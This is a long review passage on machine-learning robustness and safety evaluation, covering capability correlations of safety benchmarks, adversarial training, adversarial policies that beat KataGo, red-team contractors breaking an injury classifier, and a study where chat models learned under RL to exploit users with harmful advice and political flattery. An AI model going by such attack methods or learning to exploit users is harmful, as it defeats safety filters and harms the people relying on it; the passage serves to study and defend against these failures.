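The study covers two of the four kinds of robustness test introduced at the beginning, unusual photographs and adversarial attacks. It gives no capabilities correlation for ImageNet-C, though Ren and colleagues mention that later researchers moved away from early corruption metrics that controlled for ordinary accuracy. They also left out anomaly detection, the main example in 2022, and describe it as an area without well-established benchmarks. But OpenOOD had existed since 2022, and the paper cites a later version of it.

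The moderate correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 26 chat models. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −63% to +8% for human jailbreaks, and 62% to 91% for ANLI. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the approximation treats the models as independent, but eight of them are sizes of one model, Qwen-1.5. This uncertainty could explain the differences among the three jailbreak sets, but not the larger gap between those sets and ANLI.

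The models are also old. All 26 were openly available by 2024, and the team left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons. They did calculate a capability score for one closed model, GPT-4o, and found a clear gap between it and the rest. Applying the 2024 correlations to current systems is therefore extrapolation.

### Criticism and replies

In the comments on a companion essay, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, one reader objected that correlation measures the wrong thing. If safety scores rise in perfect order with capability, but only from 70% to 72%, the correlation is 100% even though the gain is too small to advertise. The reader argued that a developer who wants to pass off capability as safety needs a benchmark on which capability brings large gains, and that the slope of the regression line measures the size of those gains. A member of the study's team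 replied that they had focused on correlation because they wanted a standard measure across benchmarks, but agreed that the spread of scores across models expresses the point more naturally. If capable and weak models get nearly the same score, a large jump from a new safety method will still stand out.

Another reader in the same discussion argued that the correlation reflects the history of AI more than it reflects a benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also incorporate more safety research, which could produce a correlation by itself. The reader added that researchers could artificially lower a correlation by choosing more safety-trained models.

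A change to one model can reverse the sign of the correlation. In the example of five invented models, if model D's developer added a defence that raised its attack resistance from 40% to 90%, the correlation would change from −30% to +20%, though no model had become more capable. The team member accepted that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, and called them a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist. The team member also thought the method made most sense for models built with similar techniques, or even from the same family.

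The same reader asked why the team had not averaged the capability benchmarks instead. The reply was that principal component analysis gives more weight to benchmarks that better distinguish between models, but that an average would probably lead to similar conclusions. In the invented example, averaging the rescaled scores puts the five models in the same order.

### Newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked for similar patterns among models released in 2024 and 2025. They mainly studied agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks, and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability had a 60% correlation with success on customer service tasks, but an 8% correlation with resistance to jailbreaks across 21 models. When they expanded the group to 41 models, the jailbreak correlation was 34%,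 with a 95% interval from 3% to 60%.

The jailbreak correlations were negative in 2024 and zero or positive in 2026. More safety training in the most capable models could explain this difference. But the two studies used different prompts, scoring and capability tests, and Wang and colleagues could not rule out that the change from 8% to 34% was due to chance.

Their work also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models, they found a correlation of −64% between avoiding harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour by other agents, which suggested a trade-off between caution and good judgement. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had correlations of at least 50%, positive or negative.

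The relationship was also unstable among models from the same developer, the comparison that the reply on the forum had recommended. Six organisations had at least four models each in the expanded group. The correlation between capability and safety was positive for some and negative for others, and averaged 26% for jailbreaks. But safety differed considerably between organisations even after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability. This is some evidence that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability, though each organisation contributed few models and the capability tests did not measure skill at using tools.

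### Is there a general factor?

Ren and colleagues' capability score is based on the idea that one underlying factor accounts for much of the difference between models. They cite a 2023 paper by David Ilić that applied factor analysis to language model benchmarks. In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they suggest that most benchmarks tend to measure a similar factor.

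Any group of positively correlated benchmarks will produce a large first component. That component could reflect a single general ability, or many separate skills that improve together when developers spend more on training. The very high correlation with computing power is compatible with either explanation. The distinction matters little for the study, since a safety score that rises with spending on training will rise anyway in both cases.

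Safety benchmarks show much less sign of a common factor. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of 22% between agent-safety scores, and in a standard test, no component was stronger than random data would produce, although 18 models are too few to be conclusive. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found low agreement when it compared 12 models on four benchmarks. *DeepSight* (2026) evaluated 14 models on nine kinds of risk and found that a model that did better than others on one kind often did not do better on the rest. The question of whether safety rises with capability may therefore have no single answer, because different safety scores do not rise together.

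### Low correlation and the quality of a benchmark

Ren and colleagues state that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that scored models by tossing coins would have a capabilities correlation of about zero. Less extreme noise also lowers the correlation. If repeated runs of a safety test have a correlation of only 25% with each other, a true correlation of 80% with capability will appear as 80% × √0.25, or 40%. The test will then look independent of capability because it is unreliable. This is a realistic concern, since Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks in *Measuring what matters* and concluded that very few were rigorous.

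A test can also be reliable and weakly correlated with capability, but easy to exploit. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. One possible score is specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly labels safe. Specificity had a correlation of only 16% with MMLU, but a model that labelled every record safe would get a perfect score. Balanced accuracy prevents this by also measuring how many harmful records the model identifies, and it had a correlation of 71% with MMLU.

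A more direct check is whether a benchmark predicts harmful behaviour that it did not measure. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, reused scores from the 2024 study for 11 of its smaller chat models. They trained each model further in three simulated settings, where some users rewarded harmful advice or political flattery, and measured how far the model learned to exploit those users. Although jailbreak resistance was independent of capability, it predicted the resulting harm poorly in this test, with correlations of only −9%, 7% and 21%.

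Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion, was the best predictor among the safety benchmarks. In a setting where users asked for advice about risky behaviour, models with safer sycophancy scores learned less harmful behaviour, with a correlation of −87%. But sycophancy's capabilities correlation in the 2024 study was −66.8%, which is not low. The capability score alone predicted harm slightly better in the same setting, at 90%, so the sycophancy test may have worked largely because it also measured capability. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test whether sycophancy scores improved the prediction once capability was known, and with 11 models they would have had little chance of separating the two.

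## Controlled comparisons: methods that change robustness and what they do to accuracy

Researchers can isolate what a method contributes by training the same network with and without it, then comparing robustness and standard accuracy. If robustness rises while accuracy stays level or falls, better accuracy cannot explain the gain. If both rise, the robustness gain may be no larger than the usual trend predicts for a more accurate network.

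*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack. According to a curve fitted to its results, the pixel change needed for a successful attack shrinks by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. One possible reason is that more accurate classifiers react to finer details, such as those that separate dog breeds, which gives an attacker more to exploit. But the classifiers differed in many ways at once, so the comparison cannot show how to make any one of them harder to attack, or how that would affect its accuracy.

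### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training solves a harder problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, L the loss and Δ the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that change no pixel by more than ε. In practice, the computer alternates between attack and defence. It first searches for a harmful change by taking several small gradient steps and pulling any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit, which is called projected gradient descent (PGD). It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image. With ten search steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson,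 Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained some networks ordinarily and others adversarially, then attacked them. Each arrow in the table below goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with adversarial training. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and largest pixel change | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
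|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.3% → 99.4% | 29.5% → 95.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.3% → 97.4% | 0.0% → 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.2% → 89.6% | 1.0% → 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.2% → 86.5% | 0.1% → 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.2% → 79.6% | 0.0% → 41.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks classified clean images less accurately, so better classification cannot explain their gains in robustness. The loss of accuracy grows with the size of the changes the network has to withstand, and there was no loss for the smallest changes to handwritten digits. Adding clean images to the training reduced both the loss of accuracy and the gain in robustness. At 8/255, a network trained on half clean and half altered images scored 84.7% on clean images and 37.6% under attack.

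Adversarial training can raise standard accuracy when training images are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on MNIST, where the altered images seem to have worked as extra data. As they added more training images, the benefit shrank, and then adversarial training lowered accuracy.

A loss of accuracy can make a system less safe, and is not itself evidence of safety. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the last row is right on 92.2% × (1 − q) of all inputs. The adversarially trained network is right on 79.6% × (1 − q) + 41.9% × q, so it is right more often only if q is above about 23%. For changes of up to 2/255, the threshold is just under 4%. This calculation gives every mistake equal weight, but if attackers concentrate on inputs where a mistake does great damage, such as malware that a filter should block, the robust network can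 be the safer choice even when attacks are rare.

### Why the trade-off might be unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also built a simple classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%. The other d features each follow a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

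Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label moves that mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so a classifier that relies on the average is right only 0.1% of the time. The shift is too small to change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

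A short argument shows that no cleverer classifier can escape this. Let a be a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose x₁ is right, and b its error rate on ordinary inputs whose x₁ is wrong. Its overall error rate is

δ = pa + (1 − p)b

The attack makes the weak features look as they would for the opposite label. An attacked input whose x₁ is right therefore looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class whose x₁ is wrong. The classifier labels the attacked input correctly only if it would have mislabelled that ordinary one. The same reasoning applies when x₁ is wrong, so

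accuracy under attack = pb + (1 − p)a ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

because p is at least a half. With p at 95%, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs, and one with 96% on at most 76%.

The proof depends on a problem in which the most useful information is also the most fragile. This may not be true of photographs, since people recognise objects in them well and are rarely misled by small pixel changes. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people do worse than machine learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may depend on such features and lose accuracy without them.

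*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) applies similar reasoning to distribution shift. Shortcuts that work only in the training environment raise standard accuracy, so methods that discourage them often lower it. On this view, some of the lost accuracy would have disappeared outside the test set anyway. The paper recommends that models rely on the causes of the label instead of shortcuts, because these causes remain predictive when conditions change.

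### Better detection at the same accuracy

For anomaly detection, researchers can avoid the trade-off by changing only how the detector calculates its score, which leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged. But the gains can be small or unreliable, as the mixed results for the maximum logit showed.

Another approach, by Liang and colleagues, slightly alters an input's pixels before the network calculates its confidence, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs easier to tell apart. However, Liang's team tailored the settings to each source of anomalies, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) point out in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, and nobody can do that for an unanticipated hazard.

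Outlier Exposure changes the classifier itself. Hendrycks and colleagues took a trained classifier f and continued its training with the loss

E[−ln f_y(x)] + λ E[H(U; f(x′))]

The first term is the usual loss for a familiar image x with label y. In the second, x′ is an image from a large and varied collection of outliers, and H(U; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities for all classes and the classifier's output. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is 2.3 if the classifier gives each class 10%, and 4.2 if it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. The network therefore learns to spread its probabilities more evenly for outliers while still giving high-confidence predictions for familiar images. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

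The table shows detection with the softmax score before and after this extra training:

| Familiar data | AUROC | False alarm rate when catching 95% of anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 97.8% | 34.9% → 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% → 87.9% | 62.7% → 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% → 92.2% | 66.3% → 14.0% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 66.5% → 90.6% | 63.5% → 28.2% |

The test anomalies came from different datasets than the training outliers, and some were very different in kind. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural images as outliers also learned to detect emojis and letters from street signs. The outliers seem to need real variety, because a network trained with noisy images as outliers memorised the noise and got no better at detecting new anomalies.

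Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that Outlier Exposure would have a negligible effect on classification accuracy. Stable accuracy was therefore a condition of the experiment, and a different λ might have lowered accuracy more. But because it stayed level, better classification cannot explain the 27-point rise on Tiny ImageNet, which makes Outlier Exposure a strong candidate for differential safety progress. The extra pictures are a more plausible explanation. A company can expect gains this large only if its outlier collection helps the network learn about the anomalies it will encounter.

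### AdvProp

Pretraining, self-supervised learning and data augmentation can improve robustness and standard accuracy together. Training on adversarial examples can also improve accuracy on a large dataset. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy because clean and adversarially altered images have different statistics. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using the mean and variance of each batch of images. If a batch mixes clean and altered images, the mean and variance suit neither. The paper's method, AdvProp, gives altered images their own normalisation layers during training, while both kinds of image share the rest of the network. The finished classifier uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

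Ordinary adversarial training, on a mixture of clean and altered images, lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.7% to 73.5%, while AdvProp raised it to 77.1%. AdvProp also helped larger EfficientNets more than smaller ones. In this family of networks, numbered B0 to B7 in order of size, it added at most 0.4 points to those smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 points to those larger than B4. Separate normalisation does not fully explain the gains, because with small pixel changes even ordinary adversarial training raised B7 from 84.5% to 85.1%, close to the 85.2% it reached with AdvProp.

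Robustness to corruptions and unusual photographs improved as well. The EfficientNet results make it possible to check whether these gains exceed what higher accuracy would bring:

| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B5, ordinary | 83.7% | 29.4% | 62.3% |
| B5, AdvProp | 84.3% | 34.4% | 56.2% |
| B6, ordinary | 84.2% | 34.5% | 60.6% |
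| B7, ordinary | 84.5% | 37.7% | 59.4% |
| B7, AdvProp | 85.2% | 44.7% | 52.9% |

B5 with AdvProp and B6 with ordinary training have almost the same ImageNet accuracy and almost the same score on ImageNet-A, so on ImageNet-A AdvProp helped about as much as a slightly larger network would. On ImageNet-C, however, B5 with AdvProp has a corruption error 4.4 points lower, which accuracy does not explain. A developer could report both improvements as robustness, though only the one on ImageNet-C looks like differential progress. Xie and colleagues give no results for accuracy under attack, so the paper does not show whether AdvProp makes a classifier more secure.

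AdvProp improved large image classifiers in 2019, and a still larger EfficientNet trained with it reached 85.5% on ImageNet, a record at the time for a network with no extra training data. These results complicate Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 judgement that work on adversarial robustness has little effect on general capabilities, except in language models.

One defence of the 2022 judgement is that AdvProp is not meant to protect against attackers. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) distinguishes it from adversarial training because AdvProp aims for higher accuracy on clean images. But Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers to measure whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", and AdvProp uses the same PGD attack that researchers use for defence. By that standard, the research did have a capabilities externality. The effect on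 B7 was small, a gain of 0.7 points in accuracy, which is slightly less than the difference between B5 and B7.

### Robust networks on other tasks

Robustness methods can also affect capabilities that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) studied transfer learning, in which developers train a network on one large dataset and then adapt it to another task. More accurate ImageNet networks usually transfer better, but in one of the networks tested, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% and raised accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%.

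The team compared the best robust and ordinary networks on 12 image classification tasks. When they trained only a new final layer, the robust networks scored higher on all 12, by 5.2 points on average. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, from 60.1% to 81.2%. When they retrained the whole network, the average advantage fell to less than one point. The robust networks were ahead on nine tasks, level on one and behind by 0.2 points or less on two. They were also better starting points for systems that locate objects in a picture or trace their outlines.

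The best level of robustness for transfer varied by task. The strongest adversarial training helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but for most other tasks the best ε was about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues think that image resolution may explain this. Enlarging the tiny CIFAR images for an ImageNet network turns each pixel into a block, so classifying them no longer requires the fine details that robust training teaches the network to ignore. When the team shrank the other datasets' images to CIFAR size before enlarging them again, the effect of robustness on transfer was much more similar across datasets.

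Among six networks with the same level of adversarial training, ImageNet accuracy predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer with an R² of 0.97. Robustness and accuracy therefore seem to contribute separately to how well a network transfers.

A researcher who followed the 2022 advice and measured general capabilities by ImageNet accuracy would have recorded a 17-point loss for a network that was better at another task. A drop or no change on one benchmark therefore cannot rule out a capabilities externality. But the evidence for a large externality is weak, because developers often have the resources to retrain the whole network, and most of the advantage then disappears.

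### Whether scale closes the gap

Adversarial training has improved a great deal since 2018, partly through larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this can go on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 on each pixel change. They trained networks of eight sizes, mostly on pictures made by image generators, and fitted several curves to the results. For perfect generated data, one of these curves is

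L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E.

The team used the curves to divide computing power better between network size and data. One of their networks was about a percentage point more robust than an earlier leading network that had more than three times as many parameters and took the same computing power to train. Their best network scored 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous best AutoAttack score was 71.1%.

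Scale improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The three networks that Bartoldson and colleagues highlight rank in the same order on both. The negative correlation in the safetywashing study could not reveal this pattern because the sample mixed different strengths of adversarial training. Better image generators also clearly made the networks more robust by supplying more realistic training data, contrary to the judgment in the 2022 essay that general advances barely help adversarial robustness.

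However, they helped only in combination with adversarial training. The best ordinary classifiers get nearly every clean CIFAR-10 picture right, but the ordinary network that Tsipras's team attacked at 8/255 got none of the altered pictures right. Even with adversarial training, further gains from scale seem to require an extremely large amount of computation. The fitted curves level off near 90% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations to train their best network. An extrapolation across so many orders of magnitude is very uncertain, and it assumes that nobody finds a more efficient method or network design.

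To find out why the curves might level off below 100%, the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures their best network got wrong. Three team members labelled them and were right about 64% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-4. The three scored about 25 points higher on the original versions of the same pictures. If people also recognised every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

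The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, the network chose the same wrong class as most of the human labellers. Such answers may be reasonable, but the benchmark still counts them as errors. Without the invalid pictures, the best network's score rises to 79.5% and the estimated human score to 96.5%.

Part of the apparent failure thus comes from the test, although a gap of 17 points remains. The human score is only a rough guide to that gap, because it comes from three members of the research team and the attack searched for changes that would fool the network. A search for changes that fool people might have lowered the human score too.

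## Adversarial search and the difference between average-case and worst-case reliability

ImageNet-C tests average-case performance, while attacks such as PGD test worst-case performance. A system can do very well on the first kind of test and very badly on the second. In the board game Go, programs far stronger than any human lose most of their games against certain opponents that amateurs can beat.

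### Four reliability targets

Suppose a car's camera reads road signs (the numbers here are invented). It misreads 1% of daytime pictures, which make up 90% of the total, and 8% of night pictures, which make up the rest. A vandal who can put one small sticker anywhere on a sign can cause a misreading for 60% of signs. One ordinary picture in 100,000 leads to a misreading that causes a serious crash.

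Each of these facts matters for a different reliability target. Let err(x) be 1 if the system gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise. P is the distribution of ordinary inputs, P_g is the distribution within group g, and S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker could produce. C(x) is 1 only if the result is a catastrophe.

| Target | Formula | Road sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | E[err(x)], x from P | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7% |
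| Worst-group error | max over g of E[err(x)], x from P_g | 8% |
| Worst error within a set | E[max over x′ in S(x) of err(x′)], x from P | 60% |
| Probability of a catastrophic failure | Pr[C(x) = 1], x from P | 0.001% |

The probability of a catastrophe is also an average over ordinary inputs, but only catastrophes count as failures, and the number needs to be smaller than the average error.

Average error changes when the mix of inputs changes. If the car starts driving at night half the time, its average error rises from 1.7% to 4.5%, though the camera is the same. Its worst-group error stays at 8%, and no mix of day and night can push the average above that, because an average never exceeds its largest part. This limit applies only to the groups someone defined, so the car may do much worse in snow if no one made snow a group.

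### How many tests it takes to find a rare failure

A system with k nines of reliability has a failure rate of ε = 10⁻ᵏ, so each extra nine divides the number of failures by ten. Improving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point of accuracy, which would be hard to see on most plots in robustness research. But a service with a million requests a day would go from 10,000 failures a day to 1,000.

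The chance that n independent random tests find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which gives these figures:

| Failure rate | Nines | Chance of finding a failure in 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 10% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.1% | about 3,000,000 |

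A system that fails once in 10,000 uses will usually pass 1,000 tests without a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a company that decides one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car is good enough, the company would have to drive it at least 100 million miles.

A directed search can find failures much faster than random testing because it concentrates on inputs that are likely to cause them. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses, and 90% of its failures come from an unusual 1% of inputs. Within that 1%, the failure rate is 0.9%, so 1,000 tests there are almost certain to find a failure, while 1,000 random tests have about a 10% chance.

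The search would find about nine failures, but this doesn't mean that the system fails 0.9% of the time in ordinary use. To recover the ordinary rate, a tester can multiply each failure by P(x)/Q(x), where Q is the distribution that the search draws from. This is called importance sampling, and it works because

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × C(x) = Σ P(x) × C(x)

In the example, the search tests the unusual inputs 100 times as often as they occur, so each failure it finds is weighted by one hundredth. The estimate is 0.009%, while the true rate is 0.01%. The estimate is too low because a tenth of the failures lie outside the region searched, and a directed search can't count failures in regions it doesn't cover.

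Uesato and colleagues tried both uses of search on two simulated agents, a racing car that should not hit the wall and a humanoid body that should not fall over. The finished agents failed too rarely for a network to learn to predict their failures, so the team trained it on records of earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed more often. To search, they drew many starting conditions at random and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk.

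In the median case, random testing needed about 1,000 episodes to make the car crash, while adversarial search needed five. For the humanoid, random testing needed about 110,000 episodes to find a failure, and adversarial search needed 33. Training the humanoid had taken about 300,000 episodes, so a random test of the same length could still have missed every failure.

Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding one failure, because the estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. Random testing of the humanoid needed 510,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while adversarial search needed 15,000. The search reduced the number of episodes 34-fold for this task, compared with about 3,100-fold for finding a single failure.

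The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. A simpler approach, replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, was often much faster than random testing. But it found no failures for one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those cases and still failed in others.

### Accuracy on the worst group

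A model can have high average accuracy and still do badly on a group that is easy to describe. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 97.3% of test pictures right on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. On a second task, identifying celebrities' hair colour in photographs, it averaged 94.8% but got only 41.1% in its worst group.

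The team then trained networks to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). At first this hardly helped on two of the three tasks. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which makes the loss close to zero for every group, and then the largest loss and the average loss are both already as low as they can be. The new objective made a clear difference on all three only when the team also kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by stopping training early:

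| Task | Ordinary training: average, worst group | Group DRO: average, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on backgrounds | 93.8%, 6.7% | 93.2%, 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.6%, 25.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.8%, 66.0% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

The two bird classifiers differ by less than a percentage point in average accuracy but by 79 points in the worst group. This gap exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because early stopping made the ordinary network worse on rare groups. Compared with the best ordinary result for each of the three tasks, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 26, 47 and 12 points. Better general classification cannot explain these gains, since average accuracy fell slightly. They are therefore good evidence of differential progress on worst-group accuracy.

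They also depend on information that a developer may not have. Someone had to suspect that backgrounds and gender would mislead the networks, then label every training example by group. The method protects against a known shortcut but not the unknown hazards that partly motivated safety research on robustness.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go looks like a favourable case for the idea that capability brings robustness. The best programs are much stronger than any human. They learn by playing against themselves, so they have trained against an opponent from the start. An attacker can only make legal moves.

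Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary was another program that could run KataGo's network on any board position but had no access to its weights. It trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It then won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that was already much stronger than the best human players.

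Even amateurs could beat the adversary, but it won against KataGo because KataGo made blunders that a human would avoid. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the decisive loss. *Concrete Problems* described this kind of silent failure in 2016, and here it occurred in a system whose average performance was superhuman.

More search time helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. Researchers measure its search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it considers before each move. The 97.3% figure is for 4,096 visits. At one million visits the adversary won 82% of 50 games, and at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, it won 72%. Greater capability of this kind therefore made KataGo somewhat more robust, but it required far more computation.

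Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then exploited the same weakness to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

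Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on positions from known attacks. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, the team trained a new program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the network's design was to blame. New or retrained adversaries beat all three:

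| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

A test with a fixed set of attacks would have been misleading. The program trained on known positions never lost to the original adversary, so it would have scored perfectly. Further training of that adversary, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, raised its win rate to 92%. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little effort, so a benchmark built from saved attacks can show rapid progress while the program remains easy to beat.

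The defences did make attacks harder, though a defender who looked only for a perfect record would miss this improvement. One adversary trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 visits, but its training stalled when the program searched more deeply, and it won only 4% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues argue that if superhuman programs cannot be made robust in a closed game, robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended applications. This is plausible but not certain. They suspect that self-play partly causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn about strategies it would not use. Systems that learn from more varied data may not share this flaw, though they could have others. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The results do show that a system can have very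 high average skill, even at an adversarial task, and still perform poorly in the worst case.

### High-stakes reliability

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues aimed to avoid even a single catastrophic failure while a system is in use. They used injury to a fictional character as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier had to block any that introduced an injury.

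Adversarial training here meant that contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier accepted, and the team added these to its training data. They also gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The table compares the classifier before and after three rounds of this training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
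| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed in ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The ordinary test was too small to detect the improvement. Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, or about 99.9% reliability, but with so few misses the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Even if the training had halved the number of misses, this test would probably not have shown it. The search revealed a difference because it produced many more failures to compare.

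The classifier was still far from the goal. An extra 13 minutes will not deter someone who can break a filter in 26. The researchers could also find more blatant failures than their contractors did, so the times depend on the particular attackers' skill as well as the classifier's strength.

Much of the reliability on ordinary data came from setting the classifier to block anything even slightly suspicious, which required no adversarial training. This setting also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That mattered little in this task, because the story model could write another sentence and readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. It would matter more where each refusal leaves a user without an answer.

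### The case for worst-case targets

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed to much of the work on worst-case performance. He proposed the project that Ziegler and colleagues carried out, and they cite his 2019 post *Worst-case guarantees*. He also advised Wu and Hilton on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which explains why a failure that never appears in training can still matter.

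Their first reason is that a system may handle far more inputs in use than in training, so a failure too rare to show up in training can become almost inevitable in use. Good average performance is not enough if even one such failure is unacceptable.

A model's failure rate can rise when rare inputs become common. Suppose one request in a million makes a model give dangerous help. If someone publishes a prompt that works and one request in a thousand uses it, the failure rate rises about a thousandfold, though the model has not changed. A guarantee about every input in a set would still hold, because it does not depend on how often each input occurs.

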